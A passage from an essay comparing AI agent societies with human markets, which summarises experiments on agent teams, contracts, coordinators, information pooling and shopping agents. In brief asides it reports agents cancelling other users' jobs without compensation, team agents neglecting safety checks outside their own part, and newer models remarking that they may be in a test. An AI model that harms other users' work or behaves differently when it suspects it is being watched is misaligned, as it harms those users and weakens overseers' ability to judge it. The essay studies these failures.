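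Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. They recorded whether any agent in a run tested the complete program, noticed that it would miss sick patients, and tried to fix it. On average, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. When runs matched on these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points. The agents in teams had mostly stayed within their own part of the job. This explanation fits the news task less well, because the three behaviours accounted for a clear part of the gap there in only one model.

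Neither group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped, and neither did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a document, written by the manager at the start, that set out what safety required. On the sepsis task, this combination made teams about as safe as single agents or slightly safer.

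Appointing a lead agent is a modest form of central control, since the other agents keep their tasks and only the lead has to consider the whole. But the lead needs a definite responsibility. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement.

### Contracts that selfish agents write

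Agents may also cooperate without a leader if they can make binding commitments. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve much the same thing without payments. Each player may let the mediator choose for it. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both, but if only one does, the mediator defects for that player, so neither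 can gain by staying out.

In *CoopEval*, the agents wrote such contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to adopt. In other runs, they met the same partner repeatedly, or met new partners whose past behaviour they could look up (reputation). The table shows average payoffs, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the more successful models, which they could not do for reputation.

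| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | not calculated |
| New partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, imitation of successful users destroyed cooperation in large groups. Here it strengthened cooperation, because the arrangements made cooperating worthwhile and users abandoned the models that did not cooperate. The groups were much smaller, though, with two or three players in a game.

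Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain cooperation among selfish players. The proof relies on players returning to the bad outcome after a single offence, a punishment that Ostrom's team never found in practice. Universal defection also remains a possible equilibrium, so the proof does not show which arrangement agents will manage to use. When agents played, reputation did worst, and they even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

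Contracts did best partly because the experiment enforced them automatically. In the villages Ostrom studied, neighbours had to do the enforcing, and in the Californian case a court helped.

### What the coordinator knows

The coordinator in *Worse Together* starts with a large advantage because it receives every request. Another Anthropic experiment shows how much it can matter for one agent to have all the information. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that together pointed to the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

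Hayek argued that planners never have all the facts, and he considered this the most important problem. The coordinator experiments show how well central decisions work once that problem is solved. There were few enough users for one agent to read everything they wrote, and the scenarios contained everything that affected the score. The users also described their needs honestly, so the coordinator did not need a price or an auction to find out which jobs were urgent.

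Even with these advantages, Opus 5 as coordinator missed more than a third of the value that the token budget could have produced, and Sonnet 5 missed two thirds. A coordinator can evidently have the information it needs and still use it poorly. Similarly, Opus 5 teams in the clinics often had the facts they needed but did not act on them.

The failures of the separate agents are also weak evidence against markets. As with the shared online service, nobody owned any part of the token budget, and agents could cancel other users' jobs without compensating them. *Worse Together* does not include the third arrangement that Hayek's defenders would want to see, in which each researcher receives a share of the tokens and agents can sell what their users don't need.

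A coordinator seems most useful where one organisation controls the resource and can require everyone to go through it. For example, a clinic can put a single agent in charge of its calendar. But if patients' agents are searching for appointments at every clinic in a city, no single agent receives all their requests, and rival clinics may not want a shared coordinator.

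## How far agent societies resemble human markets

Castelfranchi thought that multi-agent systems were facing the same problems as human societies. If he was right, remedies that work for people might also work for software. But human markets rely on buyers and sellers who know and want different things, lose their own money when they choose badly, remember who cheated them, can go to court, and usually have time to change their plans. Software agents only partly meet these conditions.

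### What an agent is trying to do

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that economic theory describes people as optimisers, who choose the best available way to reach their goals, and that developers train AI agents to optimise too. But nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to an incomplete contract. If a contract pays a builder extra for finishing by June but omits the quality of the wiring, the builder may rush the wiring. Similarly, neither the rewards developers use in training nor a user's instructions can cover every situation an agent will meet.

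An agent that misunderstands its user can affect other people through prices. Suppose 50 shopping agents buy tea for users who prefer coffee, and another 50 do the opposite. All 100 users get the wrong drink, but total demand for each drink stays the same. If all 100 agents instead run on a model that favours tea, the price of tea rises and growers plant more tea than people want. Hadfield and Koh conclude that prices still reflect people's wants if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so prices could lose the information that Hayek valued them for.

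Agents that act for users also change bargaining. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total to two users. A user whose agent refuses to take less than 60 may well get 60, because the other side prefers 40 to nothing. If both users send such an agent, there is no deal. People can hire stubborn negotiators too, but Hadfield and Koh expect users to have much more freedom to choose an agent's preferences. Users could then compete to have the more stubborn agent and lose deals that would have benefited both sides.

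### Varied tastes, similar judgement

Agents can take their tastes from the people they serve. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them without checking back, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards. One agent matched its employee's taste but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

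The agents' judgement varies less than their users' tastes do. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market in which human traders typically produce bubbles, and found that language models priced the asset close to its true value and differed less in strategy than people do. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) also reports less variety among agents than among people. On the two congested roads, the human groups kept moving because people responded differently to the same tip.

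More variety does not always calm a market, however. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth 60. The current price depends on the average forecast for the next period:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}.$$

If all six agents forecast a price of 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 200, the price is about 193, and an agent that forecasts 60 instead earns nothing, because only accurate forecasts pay. Of the 15 models tested, some kept the price near 60 and others produced bubbles like those in the original experiment with people. When markets mixed several models, the same set-up could end in a steady price or in repeated bubbles. Forecasters in this market gain by agreeing with the crowd, whereas drivers gain by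 taking roads that others avoid, so a few independent forecasters do less to correct the crowd than a few independent drivers would.

### Losses that users do not notice

An agent loses nothing when it makes a bad deal. Its user bears the loss and can switch to a better agent, but only if the user notices. Anthropic secretly tested this by running four versions of its office market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same broken bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

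Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were colleagues who volunteered and were paid $100 each, so we can learn little from the experiment about trade between strangers. It does show a weakness in the argument that markets work because losses drive out bad choices, since people may not notice their losses. A company with thousands of agents would see the losses in its accounts, but someone who sells one old bike may never learn how much it could have sold for.

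### Reputation and law

Before traders can have a reputation, others have to be able to recognise them. Hadfield and Koh point out that even human identity is partly a legal invention. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames so it could tax people, and an ancient Athenian had to register as a citizen to own land or enforce a contract in court. Agents have no comparable system. An owner can copy an agent, rename it or give it a new task, and it is unclear which version should carry the record of a broken promise.

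Permanent records would also cause problems. An agent that broke one contract by accident could never find another partner, and users might all choose the few agents with long histories. But if agents can erase or falsify records, the records may not sustain cooperation at all.

Agents also differ in how well they judge whom to trust. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using overlapping reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Identifying a liar is more useful if the liar cannot return under a new name.

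There are two main ways to assign legal responsibility for what an agent does. Courts could make its user pay for any damage, but Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. A user who tells an agent to make a million dollars can foresee very little of what it will do. Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person, as it does a company, and require it to hold assets that a court can seize. This would answer the complaint that software traders are not hurt when they go broke, provided the agent's training gives it some reason to protect those assets.

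Agents may be able to make some commitments that people cannot. If two programs can read each other's source code, each can be written to cooperate only with a program that will do the same. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this makes cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. This approach suits short programs like the strategies that Willis and colleagues collected, but nobody can yet read a language model's billions of parameters to check how it will behave.

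### Time to adjust

People developed norms, reputation and legal remedies over thousands of years. Anthropic observes that language models have inherited the content of this history but not necessarily the habits it produced. Agents can change their behaviour within minutes, which might make up for their lack of experience but can also unsettle a market. In the experiments by Saxena and colleagues, advanced models that normally valued the asset correctly began to follow the trend when other agents did. Gemini 3 Flash increased its profits by anticipating the others, which made the price swing more widely.

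Speed and copying could also shrink the share of the economy that runs through markets. Hadfield and Koh argue that firms stop growing partly because people cannot pass on everything they know and need supervision to keep working. Copied agents can share information almost instantly, and developers may be able to train them not to shirk. If firms grow much larger as a result, managers will allocate resources that prices allocate today.

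### Pooling facts by talking

Hayek's claim that useful knowledge is scattered also applies to agents, which can pool what they know by talking or trading. To share a fact in a discussion, an agent has to realise that the others lack it and that it matters. In a market, the agent can profit from the fact without mentioning it, but the others have to infer what it knows from its trades.

Anthropic had groups of four agents pool their private facts in a hidden profile test, a method from social psychology in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly. Groups using the other models did worse than a coin toss, so the shared evidence was misleading them.

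In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) have four agents choose where to evacuate people. One is told that the river is almost level with the bridge to the west, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third is told that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the east, and a fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. The agents have to combine these facts to see that people should go north, which looks worst on the facts they all share. Li and colleagues also gave this task and two similar ones to human groups.

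| Share of correct choices | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Everyone has all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The agents were better than people at using the facts but worse at sharing them. Psychologists have long observed the same failure to share facts in people. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 review of many such experiments found that human groups talk much more about what they all know than about what only one member knows.

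Across 65 tasks and 15 models, Li and colleagues found that groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. On 18 of these tasks, they then made every agent reveal everything it knew at the start, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Accuracy rose to 80% when each agent instead had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting.

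These results confirm that scattered knowledge is a problem for agents, as Hayek said it was for people. The tasks didn't test his solution, market prices, because nothing in them had a price.

### Pooling facts by trading

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether market prices can aggregate information held by AI agents. Three agents took turns trading a contract that paid 1 if a company met its profit target and 0 if it did not. Whether the company met the target depended on its sales in three countries. The price rose automatically when agents bought the contract and fell when they sold it. To maximise its expected profit from a single trade, an agent should move the price to the probability it assigns to the company meeting its target.

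In the easy version, the contract pays if sales are strong in at least two of three countries, and each agent knows about one. Each country has an even chance of strong sales. An agent with good news therefore puts the probability at 75% and moves the price to 0.75. The next agent can infer the good news from that price, without any message from the first. If it has good news too, it knows the contract will pay and moves the price to 1.

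In the very hard version, each agent knows about sales in two of three countries, and the contract pays only if sales are strong in exactly two. Sales are actually strong in all three. If every agent reasons correctly, the first two each set the price at 0.5. The last agent has to realise that the agent before it would have set the price at 1 if sales had been weak in the country the last agent knows nothing about.

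The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the correct value.

| Version | Most capable teams, January 2026 | Newer models, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score in the medium version is less impressive than it looks, because the agent that always trades last can work out the answer without the price. The contract pays only if sales are strong in all three countries, and this agent knows they are weak in one. In the very hard version, two thirds of the newer models' markets ended with a price near 0.5, which gives an observer no indication of whether the contract will pay. Letting the agents post public comments made no detectable difference.

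Human markets are imperfect too. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's 2021 analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information. Hayek's manufacturer also has a much easier task than these agents. He uses less tin because it costs more, and he doesn't have to work out what anyone else knows. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on prices as forecasts than on prices as signals of scarcity. The percentages also don't show whether trading works better than talking, because the tasks were so different.

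### A market for Mexican food

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a more ordinary market at Microsoft. Assistants acting for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want particular dishes from a place with outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase was

$$\text{gain} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price},$$

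where the value was twice the average price of the dishes, and the fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the dishes cost $11 on average, a suitable meal for $10 brought a gain of $12, and the same meal without the outdoor seating brought a loss of $10. Consumer welfare was the sum of these gains across all customers. It left out the restaurants' profits.

When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when assistants had to search for themselves, though the leading models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Welfare also fell when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

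The assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10–30 times, although in GPT-4.1's best case it was 4.5 times. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster agent than from better food. Accepting an early offer does no harm when later ones are no better, but one of the main benefits shopping agents are supposed to bring to a market is comparing many offers with little effort.

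The restaurants could not respond to this bias, and customers could not replace their assistants, because nobody learned from one purchase to the next. The experiment also had no human shoppers, so it cannot show whether people would have been more patient.

### How much a simulation can show

In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) distinguishes theories that represent reality accurately from toy models, which can reveal the minimum needed for a pattern to appear. Most agent experiments are closer to toy models. They can show that a failure can happen without malice or a central plan, but they can't show how often it will happen elsewhere.

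Small changes in the wording of instructions can alter the results. On the three tasks that people also tried, GPT-4.1 groups were right 20–24% of the time when told to be cooperative and 47% of the time when told to share all their information. Yet in the office market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices. Results also go out of date. Henning and colleagues found that their traders kept prices sensible, but a year later Saxena and colleagues found that some models did so while others produced bubbles. The assistants in the restaurant market are now old models, and newer ones may be more patient.

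The researchers also invent the payoffs. Bansal and colleagues treated a perfect meal without the requested live music as worthless, though a real customer might have been only mildly disappointed. A formula that gave partial credit would have shrunk the losses from poor search.

In 2025, Hadfield and Koh hoped that experiments on agents would carry over to the real world better than experiments on people, because agents could not tell an experiment from the real world. But the newest models often remark that they may be in a test. The office market is a rare case of agents trading real goods for real people, though the trades counted in only one of its four versions. Better evidence may come soon. According to Galanis, the American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

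### What each side can claim

The office market gives defenders of spontaneous order some support. It produced 186 deals that nobody planned, most participants were satisfied, and prices revealed facts that no agent had disclosed. But the theory of spontaneous order has always assumed property, enforceable contracts and losses that people notice. In the office market, the employer provided the first two and guaranteed every exchange, and users did not notice their losses. The comparison therefore supports markets for agents once these conditions exist, and gives little reason to expect good results before then.

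The argument that sensible individual choices can damage the group is about harm that remains even when everyone reasons well, so these experiments support it less than the number of failures suggests. An assistant that accepts the first offer mainly hurts its own user, and the members of a hidden-profile group all want the same answer. These failures are mistakes, and better agents may stop making them, as Mythos 5 largely did. A race among restaurants to answer fastest could become an example of harm without mistakes, but nobody has yet run that market for long enough to see.

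Castelfranchi's view that harmful orders sustain themselves fits the asset market well, since a high forecast helps to produce the high price that justifies it. It also fits the users who never learned that they had the weaker agent and so had no reason to ask for a change. But none of the experiments lasted long enough to show such a pattern surviving for years. His comparison with human societies is also limited, since no human market has ever contained a thousand traders who all think the same way.

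The most striking results support designing the rules in advance. A short discussion procedure raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80%, and better search brought some assistants close to the best possible result. But in both cases the researchers already knew what a good answer looked like, and every agent had to follow their procedure. A company can impose such a procedure on its own agents, but the agents of rival companies would need a reason to reveal what they know.
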